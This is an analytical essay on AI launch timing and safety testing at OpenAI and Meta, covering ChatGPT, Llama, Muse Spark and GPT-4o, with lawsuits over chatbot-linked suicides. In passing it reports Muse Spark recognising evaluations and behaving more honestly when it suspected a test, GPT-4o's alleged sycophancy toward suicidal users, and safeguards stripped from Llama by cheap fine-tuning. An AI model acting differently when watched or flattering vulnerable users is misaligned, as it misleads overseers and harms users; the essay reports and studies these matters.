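Going by what OpenAI expected at the time, ChatGPT was cheap to give away and was not a spoiler. Altman put the average cost of a conversation at "single-digit cents". If 100,000 people, the highest guess in the betting pool, had each held one five-cent conversation a day, the bill would have been $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. That is a third of one percent of what OpenAI expected to lose in 2022 anyway. Feedback that might improve its most important model was worth that much even if no rival lost a user.

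The actual cost was far higher. Two months after the launch, ChatGPT had about five million visits a day, which would cost about $250,000 a day at five cents per visit. But by then OpenAI was building a business. It announced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, and it was forecasting revenue of $200 million for that year and $1 billion for the next.

Altman's conduct after the launch doesn't fit a spoiler either. Two people who saw the exchange told Roose that when Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet and said it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. A company that wanted to frighten its rivals' investors would have left the tweet up.

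Whether the launch was an experiment or a defensive release is harder to decide. The wish to experiment explains some of the hurry, because feedback could improve GPT-4 only if it arrived before that model's release. It doesn't explain why executives abandoned their plan in mid-November. If Roose's sources are right, they did so because they feared being upstaged. The timing of the launch is therefore best described as defensive, and the choice of what to release as an experiment that took few resources. The judgement about timing relies on anonymous insiders, so it could be wrong.

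### Safety work before the launch

ChatGPT's underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and a GPT-3.5 model had already been available for months. The rush affected the version trained for conversation and the product around it.

OpenAI described two main safeguards in its launch post. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. It also used a filter, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. The company said it had drawn on lessons from earlier models and that the training had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. It admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions and that the filter would miss some unsafe content. The post contains no test results, testing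 window or named external evaluator. Sutskever's ten questions seem to have tested the quality of the answers rather than their safety.

On the podcast, a speaker recalled the question of whether two more weeks would produce a better model, and was glad that OpenAI hadn't waited. The speakers generally thought that a company learns more from real use than from deliberating, and can undo a change that goes wrong. That argument is fair for a hosted model that struggles with arithmetic, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, since withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Users soon found ways around some of ChatGPT's safety features.

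Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise that the launch had happened, according to the article Willison quoted. OpenAI's management didn't tell the board either. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, Elizabeth Lopatto reported in The Verge. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," Toner said.

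In management's defence, few companies would brief their directors on a modest demonstration of an old model. But if a board hears only about the launches management thinks are important, it depends on management's guesses, and the highest staff guess for ChatGPT was too low by a factor of ten.

### Google and Microsoft respond

Google declared a "code red", the phrase OpenAI would use about its own competitors three years later, and fast-tracked many of its AI products. In February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard. This was a defensive release. Google had more than 90% of the search market and earned about 60% of its revenue from search, so it had a lot to lose if people began asking a chatbot instead. The code red shows that Google hurried, but not how much testing Bard missed as a result. In a 2023 paper, Toner and her co-authors wrote that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set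 off frantic corner-cutting, and praised Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released something similar.

Microsoft was in a different position as OpenAI's main investor, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. It announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, a day after Google announced Bard. Bing had about 3% of the search market. According to Kahn, Google earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, so each percentage point of the market was worth very roughly $1.8 billion a year in revenue. Microsoft could hope for a good return from winning just a few points, which was enough to justify the launch whether or not it also enjoyed making Google uncomfortable.

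### GPT-4 and the test in India

OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 while millions of people were using ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4 in March 2023. Counting back from March, that work began around September 2022, so ChatGPT came out a little less than halfway through it. The six months is OpenAI's own figure and covers more than testing.

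OpenAI said it took so long to release GPT-4 partly because it was concerned that a race among AI companies would lower safety standards and speed up the whole field. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect these risks. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also wrote that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity can achieve little when a new ability is easy to use. It had announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman.

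The early release of ChatGPT may even have helped the people testing GPT-4. Once OpenAI had a popular chatbot, no rival could upstage the company by releasing one first, so OpenAI had less reason to rush GPT-4. The model came out in early 2023, as OpenAI had planned before ChatGPT's release. There is no sign that ChatGPT's success or Google's code red brought the date forward.

Microsoft was already using GPT-4 during those months, however. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot already ran on the model. Microsoft had also deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review models before release, had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, described the episode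 in court in 2026. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

She could call the risk small in 2026 because people had been using GPT-4 for three years. At the time of the test, OpenAI was supposed to use the review to find out how large the risk was. The episode also shows that the developer's testing window is an imperfect measure of caution, because a partner with access to the model and its own reasons to hurry can release it to the public sooner.

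OpenAI's board was poorly placed to notice. An outsider who tested GPT-4 before its release found that the board had not tried the model and did not know how users could get around its safeguards, according to a note by the writer Gwern. The board later learned that Altman had not been forthcoming about a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules, according to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. That breach may have been the Indian test.

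### Musk v. Altman

Toner and Campbell gave their evidence in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He owned a competing developer, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he was suing to hold back a rival. His lawyers chose the witnesses who criticised OpenAI's safety record, though that doesn't make the testimony false. Campbell agreed under cross-examination that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

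David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance who also testified for Musk, made an argument similar to Campbell's. He was asked to assume that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion was based on that assumption and is not evidence that Musk's lawyers were right about what happened.

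OpenAI's side disputed the overall account. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI director, said that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could say little from experience about 2022. Toner herself acknowledged that the Deployment Safety Board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

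On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide who was right. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

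## Meta's open Llama models, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, the month OpenAI announced a paid ChatGPT subscription, Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA for free. Over the next two years it published the weights of larger and larger models. Meta is an obvious suspect for spoiler releases because it gave away what its rivals sold. But in April 2026 it launched a model without publishing the weights, and by October it was publishing some models and withholding others.

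### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then it could no longer control who had the weights.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. These restrictions were an ordinary commercial precaution against helping competitors, and they left OpenAI's customers free to switch to Llama 2. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was Meta's preferred partner for the launch and offered Llama 2 on its cloud service.

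Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Three months later, it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and presented it as the first open model to rival the best closed ones.

Meta's Llama 4 launch went badly. It released two models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday in April 2025. The version of Maverick it published was different from the one it had entered in a popular public ranking, and critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. A Meta executive called that accusation "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Meta had previewed a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but postponed it.

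### What Meta said it would gain

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company released Llama openly. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so Meta could publish Llama without losing the income that a closed developer would. He also didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform. Apple had long restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he feared that the owner of a closed AI model might do the same.

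Meta could have avoided that dependence by building a good model and keeping it private, but Zuckerberg argued that a model needs tools, chips and software that others wouldn't build if Meta were Llama's only user. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix.

Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasons for releasing Llama openly on an earnings call in February 2024. He said that outside users would find faults and make the models cheaper to run, that other companies' products would work more easily with Meta's if Llama became a standard, and that good researchers would want to work on it. He added that other open models would exist anyway, so keeping Llama closed would protect little.

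Unlike the company in the earlier worked example, Meta had no cloud service that free models would help it sell. Analysts cited by Columbia Journalism Review thought openness suited Meta for this reason, because Google and Amazon could host Llama for customers. Free models might instead increase the value of Meta's own apps, which earn money from advertising.

The letter slightly overstated the lack of sales. Zuckerberg had told investors in July 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta a share of the revenue, though he didn't expect this to bring in much at first. A later court filing showed that Meta had such agreements.

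### What Meta's staff wrote to each other

That filing came from a copyright suit that the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors brought over Llama's training data. The case also made public some internal Meta messages, which are in the strongest grade of evidence on motive. In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, told a colleague that "our goal needs to be GPT-4." He wrote that Meta had to learn to build the most advanced models and "win this race", and he dismissed the French developer Mistral as "peanuts".

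The messages show that Meta measured itself against OpenAI and wanted to build a better model, as any serious competitor would. To support the spoiler reading, a message would have to show Meta considering what OpenAI stood to lose if Llama were free, and none seems to have come to light. That absence means little, though, because the authors' lawyers were looking for evidence about pirated books.

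### Would publishing have paid without hurting a rival?

Meta needed language models for its own assistant, so it would have trained something like Llama in any case. The no-economic-sense test therefore applies to its decision to publish the weights. To publish them, Meta had to do some safety and support work, give up whatever it could have earned by selling access, and accept any help this gave competitors.

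Even if the entire computing bill is counted against the open release, modest gains could have covered it. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, which would cost about $62 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. If Meta then spent $10 billion running its models, outside improvements that cut that cost by 1% would save $100 million. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in a 2024 interview, using a saving of 10%. The real savings aren't public, so this shows only that the claim is plausible.

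Outsiders may not improve open models at all. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million software repositories with a similar number of AI model repositories on Hugging Face, and found that 98.91% of contributors to the models belonged to the organisation that published them or to Hugging Face itself. Users of ordinary open-source software report bugs and suggest features, whereas people who download a model mostly discuss how to use it and may adapt it without sending anything back.

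Outsiders improved the software that runs Meta's models. In March 2023, within weeks of LLaMA's release, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which let people run the model on a laptop. Meta later listed llama.cpp among the programs that could run a model it published in October 2026. Meta could benefit from such work even if nobody returned an improved copy of Llama.

The recruitment benefit is harder to judge. Researchers like to publish, but publishing also makes them better known outside the company. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, left Meta in 2023 and helped found Mistral.

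None of these gains required OpenAI or Google to lose money. Independence from a rival's platform is a mixed case, because Llama's tools needed enough users to develop well, and some of those users would otherwise have paid OpenAI. OpenAI could still have kept growing, though. The benefit depended on holding back a closed developer only if Meta's real fear was that one such developer would dominate the industry.

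Zuckerberg also wrote in his letter that Llama 3.1 405B cost roughly half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cheap models could lead businesses to make more advertisements and other material for Meta's apps, which would benefit Meta however OpenAI fared. Lower prices might also help Meta by leaving OpenAI with less to spend on an assistant that competed with Meta's for people's time, a benefit that would depend entirely on the harm to OpenAI.

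Publishing Llama therefore probably made sense for Meta even without the harm to rivals, which means it wasn't a spoiler as defined here. Meta may still have welcomed that harm. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, uses the term "strategic market openness" for companies' motives for opening their models, and links this openness to intense competition for technological leadership. Such competition can lead a company to release its models openly without intending to harm its rivals.

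### How Meta tested the Llama models

Meta's paper on Llama 2 gives an unusually clear example of safety testing delaying a release. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had tried to make the models misbehave. Meta released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but delayed one with 34 billion because it hadn't had time for enough red teaming. Meta could accept the delay because it had three other sizes to launch that day.

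Meta published two uplift studies for Llama 3.1 405B. In the first, 62 Meta employees, some experts in hacking and some novices, attempted a simulated attack using the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and the model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. In the second study, pairs of people with little or moderate relevant skill had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with Llama and some without. Specialists judged the plans and found no significant benefit from the model.

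These were serious studies for the time, but six hours of planning reveals little about what a determined group might do over months, and a small study can miss a moderate effect. Meta didn't say how long the testing took. When it launched the first Llama 3 models on April 18, 2024, it said its largest model was still training, and it released the 405B weights on July 23. The rest of the training, the work on refusals and any tests of the finished model together took at most 96 days.

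Meta published less about Llama 4. It issued no research paper at launch, and the model card described tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks without giving figures or a testing window. Asked why Meta had released the models on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." The Information had reported that Meta postponed the launch at least twice because the models were weak at reasoning and mathematics. If so, the delays may have given safety testers more time, though that wasn't their purpose.

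### Why open weights need a larger safety margin

Because a developer can't recall published weights, a fault in them can stay in use far longer than one in a hosted model. Suppose users find a dangerous fault a month after release and the company fixes it in a day. A hosted model would have exposed the public to the fault for 31 days, but if people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the exposure lasts about 730 days. The safety margin for open weights has to hold for as long as anyone uses the model, including against methods not yet invented for drawing out its abilities.

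A safety assessment of an open model has to hold even after people remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The retrained model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. The next year Dmitrii Volkov removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in half an hour. The published version's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

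The licence does not replace these safeguards. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers linked to the army had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms forbade. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* points out that it is also hard to know who is using an open model for harm.

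Zuckerberg's letter responded to some of these worries by arguing that hostile states could steal closed models anyway, since the weights fit on a thumb drive, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use open models to defend against smaller attackers. The LLaMA leak supports his point that weights get out easily. But publishing a model makes it available to everyone, while a government that steals one is, at least at first, the only new party to have it. His argument is strongest for a model that adds little to what people can already get, and a company well behind its rivals is more likely to have such a model.

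### Muse Spark: closed, then partly open

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he wondered whether sharing very large models would mainly help competitors. He probably would not have worried about this if he had been publishing weights to damage those competitors.

By then he had set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and brought in Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to lead it. The group released its models under a new name.

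| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Meta's apps, with a private API preview |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed weights |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed weights at launch |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | No decision announced on the weights |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder | Closed weights |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights of version 1.2 |

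Fortune (2026) observed that Muse Spark was even less accessible at launch than rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could build on it through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use a hosted model). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported two days earlier, however, that Meta planned to release later versions with open weights, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and check that they wouldn't add new levels of risk.

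The closure fits neither simple theory of Meta's motives well. If Meta released Llama to hurt OpenAI and Google, it stopped while both were still ahead. It may have decided that the releases weren't working, so the closure can't rule out that motive. The other theory, which Qiu and colleagues' model supports, is that openness suits a company that is behind. That explains the Llama years, but Meta was still behind when it released Muse Spark as a closed model. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta admitted to gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks. In July, when version 1.1 came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the business professor Ethan Mollick judged that the best OpenAI and Anthropic models had pulled far ahead of the rest, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*.

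Meta's plans to sell access to its models explain more of its switch away from open weights. The Decoder noted that Meta's enormous AI spending would have to start paying for itself, and *Life After Llama* described the API preview as preparation to compete for business customers. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness relied on Meta not selling access to its models. Once Meta planned to do so, publishing the weights would undercut its own revenue. Xu and colleagues cite the switch as an example of why openness should depend on a developer's competitive position and business prospects.

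In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He wrote that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, and that power would shift away from individuals if those labs took the lead (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He came closer here than anywhere in the 2024 letter to saying that Meta opens models to keep particular rivals from leading.

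Meta had other reasons to say this. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after disappointing models, reassure investors and win political support. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, read the move as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware the company doesn't control.

The way Meta kept its promise also doesn't fit a spoiler release well, because a company trying to ruin its rivals' sales would have given away its best model, on easier terms. By the time Meta published the weights, it had newer models that it kept closed. The licence limited commercial use, though many developers could use the model free. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced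 technology, for reasons of security and performance.

The safety reasons for withholding the weights were real. In April Meta had said that, to prevent chemical and biological misuse of Muse Spark, it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, and put guardrails around the hosted system. It concluded that the model was within safe margins "given its deployment context", which at the time meant mainly Meta's own apps. People who download weights can leave off the guardrails and train away the refusals. Only the filtering limits what the model knows, and users can supply some of the missing material.

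Meta's safety margin was also shrinking. Meta (2026) could not rule out that version 1.1, without safeguards, reached its safety framework's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats and for cyberattacks. It released the model because several layers of safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". A month later, Meta promised to release the weights of version 1.2, a newer model in the same series. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the promise came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

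Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested a near-launch version of the first Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected behaviour in a small subset of its alignment tests, none of them about dangerous abilities, and went ahead with the launch. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results overstate its safety margin.

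Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after the model's hosted launch, although in August it had spoken of "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). How much of that time Meta spent on testing isn't known, but the interval at least let it see how people used the model while the model could still be changed. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the open version additional safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework. It published detailed results in a model card the same day, but the full evaluation report was only "available soon", so outsiders could download the weights before they could read the report.

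## GPT-4o, May 2024

On May 13, 2024, less than four weeks after Meta released its first Llama 3 models, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a single model that could work with text, sound and images. Google's annual developer conference began the next day. OpenAI gave GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users, including free users, and charged developers half what they paid for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Families who have since sued the company say that it cut months of safety testing to a week to beat Google, and that people died as a result. There is good evidence that the testing was done in a week, but much less for the families' other claims.

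The day OpenAI chose to release GPT-4o is more suspicious than the decision to offer it free, which doesn't look like a spoiler. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and ran much faster. A faster model usually needs less computing for each answer, so OpenAI could probably afford to offer it free in the hope of selling subscriptions, regardless of any effect on Google.

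| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers start work on early versions |
| April | OpenAI's testers and leaders agree on a fallback plan |
| May 8 | OpenAI issues new rules for ChatGPT's behaviour |
| May 13 | GPT-4o launches, with text output only |
| May 14 | Google's conference opens |
| Late June | The main external red teaming ends |
| August 8 | OpenAI publishes the system card |

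### One week of tests

Most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from a Washington Post report published that summer. Three people told the Post anonymously that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and GPT-4o was the first major chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun, and testers then compressed them into a single week despite complaints from employees.

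OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. That the tests took a week is one of the better established facts in the case, since a company representative confirmed it.

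The same team member described a good deal of preparation. In April he had warned the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

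The plan was sensible, but it meant launching in May whatever the tests showed, and it depended on someone quickly recognising an alarming result. The hurry affected the people judging the results as well as those running the tests. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse them.

### Ten weeks of red teaming

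OpenAI published the system card 87 days after the launch. According to the card, external red teaming ran from early March to late June, so outsiders had spent about ten weeks trying to make versions of GPT-4o misbehave before the launch. More than 100 people from 29 countries took part, speaking a total of 45 languages. The first ten had only single exchanges with an early version. Later groups of 30 and then 65 had longer conversations, and in the last phase 65 people tried near-final versions through the iPhone app. Much of the testing concerned speech, which OpenAI had held back from the May launch. This helps explain why testing continued into June.

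Both accounts can be true because they describe different work. Red teamers explore a model and its safeguards during development, while the preparedness tests measure specific dangerous abilities. OpenAI says it ran those tests throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". The week of testing the Post described was probably this sweep. If so, OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for months but had only a week to test the version it meant to release.

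Readers of the card could also think OpenAI knew more about GPT-4o in May than it did. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's ability to act on its own and to scheme, but only after the text version was public. One study in the card, on whether the model's voice could change political opinions, surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned them again a week later, so it could not have fitted into a one-week round of testing.

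For catastrophic risks, the single week of testing probably did no harm, since a second week of the same tests would hardly have changed OpenAI's rating. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall only because its written arguments narrowly crossed the threshold for persuasion, and rated it low on everything else. With ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking problems and 1% of professional-level ones. It failed all 100 trials of copying itself and acquiring resources without help. METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4, and Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

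### Is it safe to test an earlier version?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued that rushed tests of a final model needn't be a serious problem. If a company has tested a recent version and left a large enough safety margin, it may not need to test the final one. Suppose a company won't release any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. If a version from a few weeks earlier solves 5%, the last stretch of training is very unlikely to raise that to half, but if it solves 45%, the company has to test again. GPT-4o's scores were closer to the first case.

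Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had promised something else. The Preparedness Framework said the company would evaluate all its frontier models and deploy only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. He took this to mean that OpenAI's plan depended on testing the final model, though he later conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, openly relied on a margin between tests. He also objected that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o without publishing its test results or the risk scorecard it had promised. OpenAI had said only that the model scored no higher than medium in any category.

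The argument is stronger for dangerous abilities than for everyday behaviour. A model learns most of what it knows in the long first phase of training, so an earlier version is a fair guide to whether the released model can write an attack program. Developers shape a model's tone, refusals and readiness to agree with people mainly in the later phase, and may still be adjusting them shortly before release. The lawsuits concern these behaviours, which are hard to predict from an earlier version.

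### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods. It blames the launch for this. According to the complaint, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. The complaint alleges that the company then cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

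Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in that case repeats the allegation that Altman overruled his safety team and that months of testing were cut to a week.

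These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the central one. In a November 2025 filing in the Raine case, it called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In a Claims Journal article with the same headline (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress.

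The cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge granted a request to handle twelve of them together and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen suits by July and said plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, treated whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

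Federal judge Richard Seeborg had meanwhile let a related suit go ahead over Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself after consulting ChatGPT. Seeborg doubted that the state cases would settle the matter, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither his ruling nor the February order decides whether OpenAI rushed GPT-4o or whether the model caused anyone's death.

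The state court also has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside the strict rules on defective products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, and expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation.

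### New rules on self-harm

Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its guidelines for ChatGPT with the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The Raines call this a deliberate weakening of its safeguards. As Edelson PC quotes them, the guidelines in force since July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The new rules said that when users raised mental health, the assistant should help them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, and that it "should not change or quit the conversation".

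The family's lawyers argue that the old rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The wording they quote is narrower, because someone who confides despair isn't obviously asking for content that promotes self-harm. The Carrier suit also suggests that ChatGPT didn't follow such a strict rule. In March 2024, before the change, Alice Carrier asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. By her mother's account, it answered appropriately, advising her to call a helpline, talk to someone she trusted and consider therapy. Refusing to talk to someone in that position could also do harm.

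Still, an instruction to stay in the conversation is risky if the safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer, and OpenAI has said that they can. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. If that happened to Adam, ChatGPT could have urged him to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, and also told him the other things his parents allege.

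The Raines also say that OpenAI was too hurried to find contradictions in the new rules. That may be true of the first version, but OpenAI kept the instruction not to quit the conversation when it revised the Model Spec in February 2025. It also moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, although the rules still forbade the assistant to encourage or enable it. OpenAI had had nine months to reconsider by then, so the instruction not to quit looks more like settled policy than a rushed mistake.

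### From the launch date to the harm

To blame the deaths on competition with Google, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI brought the launch forward because of Google, that it tested less as a result, that longer testing would have revealed the flaw, and that the flaw caused the deaths.

The timing suggests that OpenAI had Google in mind. Companies announce their developer conferences well in advance, so a launch on the eve of a rival's is unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI could have picked May 13 over May 20 to draw attention away from Google without having planned to wait until later in the year. The claim that Altman moved the launch forward comes from the plaintiffs, who don't say how they know. The Washington Post's report says that OpenAI's leaders set the date, but it doesn't connect the date with Google's conference or mention a plan to launch later in the year. The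 Carrier suit repeats the claim but adds no evidence. Based on public information, GPT-4o was probably a defensive release, though the lawsuits may bring out internal documents that settle the question.

The evidence that the release date put time pressure on the testing is much better, because an OpenAI representative said so. But the plaintiffs claim more than their sources support. The Post reported that the tests took a week but not how long OpenAI had planned to spend on them, so it doesn't support the claim that months of testing were cut to a week. It also didn't report that Altman overruled anyone.

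Some of the plaintiffs' other evidence is weaker than it looks. They quote William Saunders, a former research engineer, describing safety work as "rushed and not very solid", but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. They present Ilya Sutskever's resignation the day after the launch as a reaction to it, but he had been absent from the company since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. Jan Leike's departure is better evidence, because he resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

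The argument is weakest on whether more testing would have revealed the flaw. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week covered hacking, persuasion, the ability to act without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. None of them measured whether lonely people would come to depend on the model, or how it would answer a suicidal teenager after thousands of messages, so OpenAI could have spent three months on them without learning anything about either question.

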